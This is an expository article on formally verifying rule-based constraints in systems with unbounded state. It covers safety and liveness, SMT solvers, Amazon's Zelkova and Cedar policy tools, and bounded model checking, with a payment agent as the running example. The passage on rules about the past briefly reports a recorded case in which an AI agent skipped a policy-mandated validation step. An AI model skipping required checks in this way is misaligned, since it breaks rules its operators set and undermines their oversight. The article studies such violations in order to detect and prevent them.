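# Formal verification of rule-based constraints for systems with unbounded state

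## Rules, states and runs

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system obeys a stated rule. Testing checks a program on some inputs, while verification aims to show that no input or order of events can lead to a violation. Many of the rules that matter in practice are conditional. For example, a lift may move only while its doors are shut, and a bank may release a transfer only after the customer has confirmed it. Engineers now also write conditional rules for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model decides which tools to call. These agents can send messages, delete files or spend money on someone's behalf.

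If a system can be in only a modest number of situations, a computer can check the rule in each one. Esparza and Kreiker (2010), in *Three Case Studies on Verification of Infinite-State Systems*, point out that this method doesn't work for most software, because it can get into infinitely many situations. A proof then has to cover infinitely many cases in a finite argument. To explain how that could work, we first need to define exactly what a system is and what it does.

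### States, steps and a payment agent

A *state* consists of the values, at one moment, of all the variables that affect the system's future behaviour. A *transition system* describes a system by its starting states and the steps permitted from one state to the next. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (2024) recounts how he came to prefer this kind of description to program text, which adds complications irrelevant to whether the underlying algorithm is correct. Several steps may be possible from the same state, so the description can account for whatever the system's designer does not control, such as a user's next request or a language model's next choice.

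Take an agent that makes payments under a spending limit of 100. Its state consists of three integers, all 0 at the start: s is the amount spent, p is the amount reserved for a payment that has not yet gone through, and n is the number of messages sent. The agent has four actions.

| Action | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| reserve(a), for an integer a of at least 1 | s + p + a ≤ 100 | adds a to p |
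| commit | none | adds p to s, then sets p to 0 |
| cancel | none | sets p to 0 |
| message | none | adds 1 to n |

A condition like this, which must be true before a step can happen, is called a *guard*. The agent's rule is that total spending must be at most 100 after each payment it commits. Since s starts at 0 and only commit changes it, this means s ≤ 100 must hold at all times.

A *run* is a sequence of states that begins in a starting state and follows permitted steps, and it may be infinite. If each state is written as (s, p, n), one run of the agent starts at (0, 0, 0). Then reserve(60) leads to (0, 60, 0), commit to (60, 0, 0) and message to (60, 0, 1). The guard now blocks reserve(50), because 60 + 0 + 50 is more than 100, but still allows reserve(40). A *trace* is the finite record of what a system has done so far, so even an agent that runs forever has a trace at every moment.

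A state is *reachable* if some run contains it. The triple (60, 60, 0) is a state, but it is not reachable, because once the agent has spent 60, the guard keeps p from exceeding 40. A commit from (60, 60, 0) would bring s to 120. *Safety and Liveness Properties*, a set of lecture slides from RWTH Aachen, defines an *invariant* as a condition that is true in every reachable state. Verifying the payment agent therefore means showing that s ≤ 100 is an invariant.

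State is *unbounded* when the set of possible states is infinite or too large for anyone to enumerate. Esparza and Kreiker list five common causes:

- variables that range over all integers, or over structures such as lists that can keep growing
- procedure calls and new threads, which can pile up without limit before any of them finishes
- time, once the clock is part of the state
- queues of messages waiting for delivery
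- parameters that the designer leaves open, such as the number of participants in a protocol

An agent with a growing memory of its conversations has unbounded state, and so does a service that can have any number of users. A robot arm has unbounded state because its position is continuous, so there is always another position between any two.

The payment agent's state is unbounded because of n, the number of messages sent. The guard limits s and p to 5,151 possible pairs, which a laptop could check instantly, but the agent can always send one more message, so a search that visits states one at a time never ends. A person can see immediately that the number of messages is irrelevant to the rule, but a checking program has to work this out.

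Real computers are finite, but they can have too many states to check individually. If n is a 64-bit counter, the agent has about 10²³ reachable states, and a machine that checked a billion of them per second would need some three million years. Esparza and Kreiker likewise note that the physical bound exists but is too large to be of practical use. Lamport gives simplicity as another reason to use infinite sets. Schools teach arithmetic with infinitely many integers because a largest integer would complicate it.

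### Safety and liveness

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) distinguishes two types of property that a correctness proof must address. A *safety* property states that something will not happen, and a *liveness* property states that something must happen. For the payment agent, "s never exceeds 100" is a safety property, and "the agent eventually commits or cancels every reservation" would be a liveness property.

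The informal wording is slippery. "The agent never leaves a reservation unsettled forever" also sounds like something that will not happen. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave definitions that turn on what a violation looks like. They treat a property P as a set of infinite sequences of states, and extend a run that stops by repeating its last state. Let σ be any sequence outside P, and let σᵢ be its first i states. P is a safety property if for every such σ

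there is an i such that, for every infinite continuation β, the sequence σᵢβ is also outside P.

In other words, the bad thing happens at an identifiable point, and nothing that comes later can repair it.

Suppose a programmer omits p from the guard of reserve(a), so that it checks only s + a ≤ 100. The agent can then reserve 60, reserve another 60 and commit, moving through (0, 60, 0) and (0, 120, 0) to (120, 0, 0). The last state violates the rule that s ≤ 100 in every state, even if a later refund lowers s. Lamport (2019), in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness*, observes that every run that violates a safety property has a shortest initial segment that already violates it, and that the last step of that segment is to blame. Here that step is the commit, although the mistake is in the guard of reserve.

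Every violation of a safety property appears in a finite trace. An engineer can therefore print and replay the violation, and a runtime monitor can detect it when it occurs. To prove the property, it is enough to show that no finite trace violates it, even though runs may be infinite.

Alpern and Schneider define a liveness property as one that every finite sequence of states can be extended to satisfy. Suppose the payment agent must eventually settle every reservation, but it reserves 10 and then sends messages forever. It never settles the reservation, but no finite part of the trace proves this, because the next step could always be a commit. With a deadline, the requirement becomes a safety property: "the agent settles every reservation within 20 steps" is violated as soon as a reservation is still open at step 21. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the combination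 of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the agent eventually gets a confirmation, and makes no payment until it does" combines the safety property that no payment comes before confirmation with the liveness property that confirmation eventually comes. To prove the safety part, one looks for an invariant. To prove the liveness part, one typically looks for a quantity that keeps decreasing but cannot decrease forever.

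A *conditional safety rule* has the form "whenever A holds, B must hold now or must have held earlier". A trace in which A never holds satisfies the rule. Any violation can be detected in a finite trace, because the rule refers only to the present and the past. This form is less restrictive than it looks. *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* (2012) shows that a property is a safety property exactly when it can be stated as "at every moment, the trace so far satisfies a certain condition".

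### Rules about the past

Checking the rule s ≤ 100 requires only the current state. Other rules require history. For example, a system may pay invoice x only if someone approved x earlier. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorded run in which an agent broke a rule of this kind. The agent was processing dashcam video with a chain of tools. One tool estimated the camera's own motion, and another used the estimate to mark moving objects. The policy required the estimate to be validated before any other tool used it. The agent skipped that step, though it did validate the final output, which passed. Each tool call was acceptable on its own, so the missing validation is visible only in the whole trace.

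Past-time temporal logic is a notation for such rules. It extends ordinary logic with operators that refer to earlier points in the trace. *Reelay* (Ulus, 2026) gives plain definitions of the common ones. "Once A" is true if A has held at some point up to and including now. "A since B" is true if B held at some point and A has held continuously from then until now. The invoice rule becomes "always, if the agent pays x, then once approve(x)".

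Most proof methods work on single states, which don't record earlier events. A rule about the past can be handled by adding a variable that records the events it refers to. Let *Ever* be the set of all invoices approved so far. It starts empty, approve(x) adds x, and no action removes it. Let *Paid* be the set of invoices paid so far. The rule that an invoice must be approved before it is paid then becomes the invariant that *Paid* is a subset of *Ever* in every reachable state. If the agent pays x on Monday and a manager approves it on Tuesday, the invariant holds again after the approval, but the states in between have already violated it.

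*Ever* is a *history variable* (older papers say "ghost variable"). Adding one is legitimate only if it leaves the system's original behaviour unchanged. Lamport and Merz (2017), in *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+*, give a condition that guarantees this for TLA+, Lamport's language for describing systems mathematically. Each original starting condition and step must stay the same, except for an added clause that gives the new variable's value. That value may depend on the old variables, but no old variable may depend on the new one. *Counterexample-Guided Prophecy for Model Checking Modulo the Theory of Arrays* (2021) states the guarantee in terms of reachable states: the extended system reaches exactly the same combinations of old values as before. Lamport also says that extra variables can turn any safety property into an invariant.

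A history variable exists only in the proof and needs no code. The real system can act only on what its own state contains, so to pay only approved invoices, it must keep its own record of approvals. The proof must then connect that record to the rule, a step where mistakes occur.

Suppose managers can revoke approvals, and the payment system stores only those now in force, in a set *Current*. Approve(x) adds x and revoke(x) removes it. A test that doesn't use *Ever* could require *Paid* to always be a subset of *Current*. The table compares this test with two readings of the rule.

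| What happens to x | "Someone approved x earlier" | "Someone approved x, and nobody has revoked it since" | *Paid* is a subset of *Current* |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve, pay | obeyed | obeyed | true |
| approve, revoke, pay | obeyed | broken | false |
| approve, pay, revoke | obeyed | obeyed | false |

The last row is a false alarm. The payment was proper when the agent made it, and it looks like a violation only because the approval was revoked later. In the middle row, the problem is the rule's wording. Taken literally, the rule permits a payment on an approval that has already been revoked, and a proof that uses *Ever* would allow that payment. Whoever wrote the rule almost certainly meant "not revoked since".

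For that intended rule, *Current* holds the right information, but the test has to happen at the moment of payment. One way to do this is to add a flag, *bad*, that starts false and becomes true if the agent ever pays an invoice that is not in *Current*. The invariant to prove is then that *bad* stays false. The flag becomes true on the middle row but not on the last row.

For one particular invoice, either reading needs a single bit of memory, with one update per step:

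- once approved = someone approves x now, or the bit was already true
- approved and not revoked since = someone approves x now, or the bit was already true and nobody revokes x now

*Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring* (2026) states that operators of this kind, without time limits, need only the current input and the previous step's result. Havelund and Rosu (2002), in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, built a generator that turns any past-time formula into a checking program whose memory depends on the size of the formula, not on the length of the trace. This memory bound holds for formulas without data values. If a rule needs one bit per invoice and the number of invoices is unlimited, the stored state is unbounded, so a rule can itself bring unbounded state into a proof about an otherwise finite system. Rules over data values are not rare, and Basin, Klaedtke and Müller,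 in *Policy Monitoring in First-Order Temporal Logic*, use them to express realistic security and compliance policies.

### What a verdict is worth

A checker takes a transition system and a rule and tries to determine whether the system is safe, meaning that it obeys the rule. The checker is *sound* if it never reports that an unsafe system is safe, and *complete* if it proves every safe system safe. Soundness alone is easy to achieve by never answering "safe", and completeness alone by always answering it. No checker is both sound and complete for all systems with unbounded state, so most verification methods are sound but fail to prove some safe systems safe.

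Verification tools often use *over-approximation*, which replaces the set of reachable states with a simpler set that contains all of them and perhaps others. If no state in the simpler set breaks the rule, no reachable state does. If some state in it does break the rule, the system may still be correct, because that state may be unreachable.

This happens with the payment agent if a checker keeps only a separate range for each variable. It finds that p can be anything from 0 to 100 and that, after a commit, s can be too. Both ranges are correct, but together they allow the unreachable states (60, 60, 0) and (100, 100, 0), and a further commit from the second would give s = 200. Because the checker loses the connection between s and p, it fails to prove a rule that is true. Esparza and Kreiker describe a similar loss with *widening*, a technique that makes a search through growing sets of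 states finish by enlarging the sets in bigger jumps. These jumps sometimes add states the system cannot reach.

Testing, by contrast, can miss violations but does not report false ones, because it covers only reachable states, and not all of them. Finding no violations therefore does not prove that there are none.

### Learned components

All of this assumes that someone can write down the permitted steps. A *learned component* is a part whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote, such as a neural network that steers a vehicle or a language model that picks an agent's next action. One option is to assume nothing about its output and prove the rule for every choice it could make. Li and colleagues take this approach, treating the agent as untrusted and checking its actions from outside. Another option is to analyse the component's weights, the numbers set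 by training, and calculate what it can output over a whole range of inputs. A third is to sample its behaviour, running it many times to estimate how often it breaks the rule.

For the payment agent, the proof needs no assumptions about how the model chooses actions. The transition system allows the four actions in any order that the guards permit, so a proof that s never exceeds 100 would hold for any model, provided that the guards are ordinary code that the model cannot change or bypass.

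## How an SMT solver checks a rule

The payment agent's guard and its rule are each a line of arithmetic, so we can use an *SMT solver* to check whether a single step can break the rule. An SMT solver takes a logical formula over integers, real numbers, arrays or similar data and tries to decide whether any values make the formula true. SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories", where a *theory* fixes what the symbols mean, for example that + is addition. Two widely used solvers are Z3, which began at Microsoft Research, and cvc5, from Stanford and the University of Iowa.

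### Turning a rule into a formula

To check whether a step can break a rule, an engineer joins three things with "and": a description of the state before the step, a description of the action, and the negation of the rule. Any values that satisfy all three at once describe a violation.

Suppose that the amount spent, s, and the amount reserved, p, must never add up to more than 100. The action reserve(a) does not change s, and p′ is the value of p after the action.

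| Part | Formula |
|---|---|
| State before the step | s ≥ 0 and p ≥ 0 |
| Action | a ≥ 1 and s + p + a ≤ 100 and p′ = p + a |
| Negated rule | s + p′ > 100 |

No integers satisfy all of this. Replacing p′ with p + a turns the last line into s + p + a > 100, which contradicts the guard. The solver returns *unsatisfiable*, which proves that reserve cannot break the rule, whatever the amounts. It covers the infinitely many combinations of s, p and a in a short calculation by adding and subtracting the inequalities until it reaches something impossible, such as 0 ≥ 1.

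If the guard checks only s + a ≤ 100, as in the programmer's mistake described earlier, the formula becomes *satisfiable*, and the solver returns values that make it true, such as s = 0, p = 60 and a = 60. These values are a *counterexample*, and they describe the second reservation of 60 that let the agent overspend. Because the solver has no information about the system beyond the formula, a counterexample may begin in a state that the agent can never reach if the description of the starting state is too loose.

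The negation of a conditional rule, "if A then B", is "A and not B". *Prove It, Part 2* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon post about checking the output of language models, gives the example of a lender's rule that if the down payment is under 20 percent, the mortgage cannot be a conventional one. A mortgage violates this rule if the down payment is under 20 percent and the mortgage is conventional. A $30,000 down payment on a $350,000 house is 8.57 percent, so the solver rejects the claim that this buyer qualifies for a conventional mortgage.

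### Inside the solver

The reserve formula contains only "and". Most formulas also contain "or", because a system usually has several possible actions, and the number of combinations grows quickly. The standard method, *DPLL(T)*, handles these formulas with a loop between two programs. One searches for a combination of true and false that satisfies the formula's logic, and the other checks whether that combination is arithmetically possible. DPLL stands for Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, who invented the search method, and T stands for theory.

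Suppose the agent settles a reservation, either by commit or by cancel, and that s + p was at most 100 beforehand. Can the amount spent afterwards, s′, exceed 100? The formula uses five facts:

- A: s + p ≤ 100
- B: p ≥ 0
- C: s′ = s + p (the agent commits)
- D: s′ = s (the agent cancels)
- E: s′ > 100 (the negated rule)

The formula is "A and B and (C or D) and E". The solver handles it as follows.

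1. The Boolean search treats the letters as switches and ignores the arithmetic. A, B and E have to be true. For the "or", it tries C.
2. The theory solver looks at the inequalities behind the letters. A and C together give s′ ≤ 100, which contradicts E. It rejects the combination and returns the reason: A, C and E cannot all be true.
3. The Boolean search adds this reason to the formula as a new condition. Since A and E must be true, C must be false, which leaves D.
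4. The theory solver checks again. A and B give s ≤ 100, and D makes s′ equal to s, which contradicts E. The reason this time is that A, B, D and E cannot all be true.
5. With both reasons added, no combination of true and false is left. The formula is unsatisfiable, so neither way of settling the reservation can break the limit.

If the theory solver had accepted a combination, its values for s, p and s′ would have been a counterexample.

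The loop depends on short reasons because they eliminate more combinations. A formula with 40 facts has about a trillion combinations, and a reason that involves only three of the facts eliminates an eighth of them. Working solvers also check partial combinations, so they can abandon one that fails before assigning every fact.

Many formulas mix several kinds of data. Suppose that a bank's fee depends in some unspecified way on the amount of a payment, and that two payments a and b satisfy a ≤ b, b ≤ a and fee(a) ≠ fee(b). An arithmetic solver alone cannot detect that these conditions conflict, because it has no information about fees, and neither can a solver for unspecified functions, because it cannot interpret ≤. In 1979 Greg Nelson and Derek Oppen published a method for combining such solvers, in which the solvers exchange equalities between the variables they share. Here the arithmetic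 solver deduces a = b and passes it to the function solver, which deduces fee(a) = fee(b), contradicting fee(a) ≠ fee(b).

The method requires that the theories share no symbols except equality and that neither limits the number of objects. Integers need extra work. If x is an integer from 1 to 2, arithmetic alone does not settle whether x is 1 or 2, so the solver has to try both.

When a formula is unsatisfiable, a solver can report an *unsatisfiable core*, a subset of the conditions that is already contradictory. For the reserve step, the guard, the update p′ = p + a and the negated rule form such a core, so the conditions s ≥ 0, p ≥ 0 and a ≥ 1 are not needed. If the formula had included the message counter n, the core could have left that out too. A program can use the core in this way to detect that the number of messages is irrelevant to the spending limit.

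Cores can also expose an empty proof. If someone types a ≥ 101 instead of a ≥ 1, the guard makes every reservation impossible, and the solver returns "unsatisfiable" for any rule. A core that omits the negated rule reveals the mistake, but a formula can have several cores, and the solver may report one that includes the negated rule. It is safer to remove the negated rule and check that the rest is satisfiable.

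### What solvers can decide

The theory determines whether a solver is sure to finish. A problem is *decidable* if some method always reaches the right answer in finite time, though that time may be very long. In the table, "NP-complete" means every known method takes exponential time on the worst inputs. *Quantifiers* are the phrases "for every" and "there exists", and only the last two rows allow them.

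| Theory | Example | Decidable? | Cost in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear real arithmetic | 2x + 3y ≤ 7 | Yes | Polynomial time if only "and" joins the conditions, NP-complete with "or" |
| Linear integer arithmetic | s + p + a ≤ 100 | Yes | NP-complete, even with only "and" |
| Bit-vectors of fixed width | 64-bit addition that wraps around | Yes | NP-complete |
| Arrays without quantifiers | reading one cell after writing another | Yes | NP-complete |
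| Nonlinear real arithmetic | xy ≤ 1 over the reals | Yes | Doubly exponential for the standard complete method |
| Nonlinear integer arithmetic | xy = z² + 1 over the integers | No | No method works for every formula |
| Quantified formulas in general | every account has a manager, who also has an account | No | The search may never end |
| Bernays-Schönfinkel formulas (EPR) | every paid invoice is approved | Yes | NEXPTIME-complete, which is harder than NP-complete |

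The payment agent needs only linear integer arithmetic. This would still be enough with a fixed fee of 3 percent, but not with an unknown fee rate, because the formula would then multiply two variables. Rewording a rule sometimes avoids nonlinear arithmetic. The lender's rule divides one unknown, the down payment, by another, the price, but "five times the down payment is less than the price" expresses the same condition linearly.

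The last two rows differ because of where new objects can come from. If every account has a manager with an account, that manager has a manager too, and the chain may go on forever. In the Bernays-Schönfinkel fragment, also called EPR ("effectively propositional"), each "there exists" comes before any "for every", and no functions map one object to another. Such a formula cannot generate new objects, so a solver only has to check each "for every" on the finitely many objects the formula names.

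Besides "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable", a solver can return *unknown*. This happens when its methods don't fully cover the formula. The solver can also run out of time or memory. In both cases, we still don't know whether the rule holds, so a sound checker has to report that it has no proof.

A timeout can happen even when the theory is decidable and the question is small. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues ran into this problem while building Zelkova, a tool that checks who can access data in Amazon's cloud (*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*). They wanted to know whether any text matches the pattern ab\*b\*b\*b but not a\*b\*b\*b. If a star stands for any sequence of characters, the answer is no, because the first star in the second pattern can match the extra b. Z3 and CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5, both failed to answer.

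Amazon therefore wrote an extension of Z3 that converts such patterns into finite automata, simple machines that read text one character at a time. Zelkova runs all three solvers in parallel and takes the first answer. The extension was the fastest on only 525 of one million sampled satisfiable questions, often ones that the other two solvers never finished, and on none of a million unsatisfiable questions.

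### Checking a rulebook before anything runs

An SMT solver is easiest to use when the rules don't involve a sequence of steps. An access policy, for example, is a list of rules that permit or forbid requests. Each rule is a condition on a single request, so the whole list can be written as one formula. In Zelkova, that formula is "some allow rule matches and no deny rule matches". A solver can then compare policies across all possible requests before the system starts.

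Suppose the payment agent's rulebook has one rule, which permits a reservation if s + p + a ≤ 100, and someone proposes changes. In each case, s and p are at least 0.

| Question | Formula to test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Would a rule that forbids reservations over 50 conflict with the permit? | s + p + a ≤ 100 and a > 50 | Satisfiable: with s = 0, p = 0 and a = 60, both rules apply |
| Would a rule that forbids reservations over 100 be redundant? | s + p + a ≤ 100 and a > 100 | Unsatisfiable: the permit already excludes them |
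| Would a revised permit, "s + a ≤ 100 and p = 0", allow anything new? | s + a ≤ 100 and p = 0 and s + p + a > 100 | Unsatisfiable: it allows nothing new |

A conflict is not necessarily an error. In Amazon's policy languages, a deny rule always overrides a permit, so the new rule would only lower the limit on single reservations. The revised permit passes its test, but it blocks some reservations that the old one allowed, such as a = 10 when s = 0 and p = 10. To find these, the engineer must also run the comparison in the other direction.

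Zelkova's basic operation is to check whether one policy allows every request that another allows. Backes and colleagues illustrate it with two policies for a university course. Policy X lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everyone read everything in the course folder, except that students may not read the answers. The solver proves that Y allows every request that X allows. The reverse is false, because "everyone" in Y includes people outside the university, who could read the answers.

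An administrator can also write a security requirement as a policy, for example one that allows file downloads only from the university's private network. Any policy that permits no more than this one meets the requirement. Comparing policies that contain wildcards is PSPACE-complete, which researchers believe is harder than NP-complete. Even so, Backes and colleagues report that Zelkova answered 99 percent of one million randomly selected queries within 160 milliseconds each.

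An example from Backes and colleagues suggests that Zelkova's formal guarantees are needed for policies like these, although *Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a conference talk that presents its speakers' simplified version of Zelkova, argues that they probably are not. In the example, two policies for a message queue both restrict where messages may come from and differ only in the prefix "ForAllValues" on that condition. With the prefix, the condition also holds for a message that lists no source, so anyone can write to the queue. A simpler checker without a solver could look for this prefix, but only if its author already knew about the problem.

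Zelkova had to accept Amazon's existing policy language. According to *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026), Zelkova's encoding is sound but not complete, so it can fail to confirm a correct policy. Amazon's engineers chose the features of a newer language, Cedar, with the solver in mind. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) explains how they kept the language's encoding sound, complete and decidable.

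Groups in Cedar were difficult to encode because they can contain other groups, but no group may contain itself, even indirectly. If the formula omits this restriction, the solver can raise a false alarm based on an impossible case where team A is in team B and team B is in team A. Excluding such cases with the condition "for every team, the team is not inside itself" and a similar one for groups within groups requires quantifiers, which make the encoding undecidable and lead to timeouts and "unknown" results.

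Cutler and colleagues noticed that a policy refers to only finitely many users, groups and resources, which they call the policy's *footprint*. They state the conditions separately for each member of the footprint, so the formula needs no quantifiers. In the example, the footprint is A and B, and the formula now includes "A is not inside A" and "if A is inside B, then A is inside everything that B is inside". If A is inside B and B is inside A, the second condition implies that A is inside A. This contradicts the first condition, so the solver rejects the false alarm.

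The solver may still put impossible groups outside the footprint, so Torlak's program for extracting counterexamples deletes all group memberships there. Evaluating the policy never involves those memberships, so the counterexample is still valid, and it could now actually occur.

Decidability limits what policies can express. Cedar has no general loops and allows multiplication only by constants. Rego, a competing language, allows recursive rules, but it builds on the logic language Datalog, and Cutler and colleagues point out that no method can always decide whether two Datalog programs are equivalent.

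One example of a real mistake involves a to-do list application. Its policies let any user create lists and see which lists they own, but forbid interns from creating any. An engineer merges these policies into one rule that excludes interns from both actions. When checking whether the two versions are equivalent, the solver returns a request from an intern named aaron to see his own lists, which only the original policies allow. On three sample applications, encoding and solving such comparisons took about 45 to 135 milliseconds in total.

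Torlak reports similar speeds for five analyses in an Amazon service: whether a policy denies everything, whether it allows everything, whether one policy's permissions include another's, whether two are equivalent, and whether they never allow the same request. On eight sample applications, the median question took less than 40 milliseconds to solve, and the tool found likely mistakes in three of the applications. Amazon also runs similar checks on policies for AI agents. Buliani and colleagues write that, before deployment, its service looks for rules that allow everything, deny everything or have no effect.

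### Speed, bugs and checkable proofs

Results from the annual solver competition show how much Cedar gains by avoiding quantifiers. SMT-COMP (2025) allowed 20 minutes per problem. The leading solver for linear integer arithmetic with quantifiers, Z3-alpha, solved 234 of 300 problems. SMT-COMP's *Equality (Single Query Track)* (2025) covers 4,426 problems about unspecified functions and data structures, also with quantifiers. The winner, cvc5, solved 1,714 and ran out of time on the rest.

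According to SMT-COMP (2025), cvc5 solved 1,479 of 2,520 problems in a category that combines quantifiers with arrays, bit-vectors and nonlinear arithmetic. All 1,479 were unsatisfiable. A solver needs only a few well-chosen cases to refute a "for every" condition, but it has to account for all cases to show that the condition can hold. The solved problems took about two seconds each on average, while 994 others reached the 20-minute limit, so a somewhat longer limit would probably not have helped much. These problems are not a random sample of those engineers need to solve, so the percentages are a poor guide to how well a solver will do on a particular project.

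Solvers are large programs and can give wrong answers. Testers have found such errors in both Z3 and CVC4 by running them on randomly altered formulas. The competition recorded no errors for cvc5 or Z3-alpha in these categories, but this is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems, because developers routinely test their solvers on the same public collection of problems.

A wrong "satisfiable" answer is easy to catch by putting the solver's values into the formula and checking whether it comes out true. A wrong "unsatisfiable" answer is more dangerous because it may lead people to accept an unsafe system as safe. Some solvers, including cvc5, can therefore print a proof with the answer. For the reserve step, the proof would consist of the substitution for p′ and the contradiction with the guard. A separate checker, much smaller than the solver, can then confirm each step, so people need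 to trust only the checker. However, the proofs can be very long, and solvers do not yet produce fully detailed ones for every theory.

The translation from policy to formula can also contain bugs. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error during evaluation. A forbid rule that causes an error therefore blocks nothing, so the formula has to represent errors exactly. Torlak reports that error handling was a source of subtle bugs, which the team found when they tried to prove the translation correct in Lean, a language for writing computer-checked proofs. The finished proofs are more than 21,000 lines long, about ten times the length of the program they cover.

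Even these proofs depend on the solver, since Torlak's theorems begin with the condition "if the solver is correct". That condition is more accurate than the description by Buliani and colleagues, who call the solver's step "mathematically sound by definition" and tell customers not to worry about it. The theorems also apply only to the version in Lean. Amazon's live service runs a separate version in the programming language Rust, and engineers compare the two every day on random inputs.

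## Bounded model checking of every run up to a fixed length

Some rules fail only after a particular sequence of steps, so checking each step separately is not enough. *Bounded model checking* searches every run of up to k steps for a violation, where the engineer chooses k. *Bounded Model Checking* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003) describes the original 1999 method, which used Boolean solvers to check finite systems such as circuits. *Lazy Theorem Proving for Bounded Model Checking over Infinite Domains* (de Moura, Rueß and Sorea, 2002) extends the method to data with infinitely many possible values, such as integers.

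### The formula

Let x₀ be the starting state and xᵢ the state after i steps. For the payment agent, each xᵢ is a triple (s, p, n). For a rule that must hold in every state, Clarke, Kroening and colleagues, in *Completeness and Complexity of Bounded Model Checking*, give a formula that amounts to this:

Start(x₀) and Step(x₀, x₁) and … and Step(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) and (Bad(x₀) or … or Bad(xₖ))

Step(x, y) means that some action leads from x to y. For the payment agent, it is the four actions joined with "or". Bad(x) means that x breaks the rule, which happens here when s > 100.

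If the formula is satisfiable, the solver's values describe a complete run from the start to the violation. Unlike the single-step check, this formula cannot produce a false alarm from an unreachable state, because every run it describes begins in a starting state. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no run breaks the rule in its first k steps. This holds for all values of all variables, whatever amounts the agent reserves and in whatever order it acts, but a run could still break the rule at step k + 1.

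The formula is also reliable only if the system can always take another step. If a system halts after two steps, it has no run of three steps, so the formula for k = 3 is unsatisfiable even if the second step broke the rule. The payment agent avoids this problem because it can always send a message. Checking k = 0, then k = 1, and so on also avoids it. *Safety Verification and Refutation by k-invariants and k-induction* (Brain, Joshi and colleagues, 2015) notes that each round then only has to test the last state, since earlier rounds have excluded violations in the others. The first counterexample this search finds is the shortest.

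Take the faulty payment agent from earlier, whose guard checks only s + a ≤ 100. Only commit can change s, and there is nothing to commit until the agent has made a reservation, so s is still 0 after one step. Within two steps, the agent can at most make one reservation and commit it, and the guard limits that reservation to 100. The solver therefore returns "unsatisfiable" for k = 0, 1 and 2. For k = 3, it can return the overspending run we have already seen, in which every guard check succeeds:

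| Step | Action | What the faulty guard checks | State afterwards (s, p, n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reserve(60) | 0 + 60 ≤ 100 | (0, 60, 0) |
| 2 | reserve(60) | 0 + 60 ≤ 100 | (0, 120, 0) |
| 3 | commit | nothing | (120, 0, 0) |

Only the sequence breaks the rule.

### A fault beyond the bound

Now suppose the guard is correct until n reaches 1,000 and faulty afterwards. This could happen if the agent keeps its list of open reservations in a memory that drops old entries once it is full. The agent still needs two reservations and a commit to overspend, but it must first send 1,000 messages, so the shortest violation takes 1,003 steps. A search to 1,002 steps finds no violation and gives the same output as it would for a correct agent.

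Code coverage wouldn't reveal the problem either. Within 1,002 steps, some runs use the faulty guard and others use commit, so the search reaches every line of the program without reaching the combination that breaks the rule.

A deeper search can take a lot of computation. With four kinds of action, there are about 10⁶⁰⁴ possible sequences of 1,003 actions, even ignoring the amounts the agent chooses. A solver can exclude most of them without trying each one, but Clarke and colleagues point out that the standard method does not keep track of the states it has visited. For example, the agent reaches (0, 60, 1) whether it reserves 60 before or after sending a message, but the solver may explore what happens next separately for each order. Thirty such choices in a row create over a billion paths, even if both options in each choice lead to the same state.

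### When a bounded search becomes a proof

A *completeness threshold* is a number of steps within which a violation must occur if one ever does. Clarke and colleagues explain that finding the smallest threshold is at least as hard as checking the rule itself. If the system is safe, the smallest threshold is 0, and otherwise it is the length of the shortest counterexample. Engineers therefore look for a larger threshold that they can calculate from the system's structure.

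One such threshold is the *reachability diameter*, the smallest number of steps within which every reachable state can be reached. Searching beyond that depth finds no new states. Every finite system has a reachability diameter, and for a system with N states it is at most N − 1, because a shortest route never visits the same state twice.

The payment agent with the correct guard has 5,151 reachable states if we leave out n, but its reachability diameter is only 3 because it can reach any of them by reserving s, committing and then reserving p, skipping any step it doesn't need. A search to three steps therefore proves that s never exceeds 100 in runs of any length. We can leave out n here because it is irrelevant to the rule, but we can't do so for the agent with the memory fault because its guard depends on n.

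The diameter is often hard to compute because the solver has to show that for every state reachable in i + 1 steps, there exists a route of at most i steps, and formulas that mix "for every" with "there exists" are difficult to solve. Biere and colleagues suggest using the length of the longest run that never repeats a state, which a solver can find without "for every". This length is always a valid threshold, but it can be much too large. For the payment agent without n, it is 200, because the agent can alternate reserve(1) and commit a hundred times before it runs out of money.

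Counters can make both thresholds useless. If n is a 64-bit counter, the agent needs about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ steps to reach the highest value of n. According to Clarke and colleagues, counters are the leading cause in hardware of extremely long runs without repeated states, and designs without counters are much easier to check. They cite a study in which about a quarter of the components had a diameter below 20.

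If n can be any integer, the diameter is infinite, because n = k + 1 can never be reached within k steps. No single depth works for all agents with this kind of memory fault, either. If the fault appears after a million messages instead of a thousand, the shortest violation moves to step 1,000,003.

Some programs with unbounded data still have a useful threshold on the size of their input. In *Completeness Thresholds for Memory Safety*, Reinhard, Fasse and Jacobs (2023) study whether a program that sorts an array of any length ever reads or writes outside the array. They first remove the code that cannot affect the answer, much as we removed n, and then work out which array lengths could expose each possible error. For one choice of the program's constants, checking arrays of length 2 is enough to determine whether such an error can occur at any length. This result covers only memory errors,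 not whether the program sorts correctly.

Tools for ordinary program code usually limit how many times each loop repeats. *Function Contracts for Bounded Model Checking of C Programs* (2026) explains how one such tool, ESBMC, checks whether the limit is high enough by adding an *unwinding assertion* to each loop. The assertion fails if some run needs more repetitions than the limit allows. If all the assertions pass, the bounded result holds for every run. This works well for encryption code that loops over exactly 256 numbers, but not for an agent that handles requests in an endless loop. There, engineers can try to remove the bound by induction, which starts from an arbitrary state instead of counting steps from the beginning.

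### Limiting objects instead of steps

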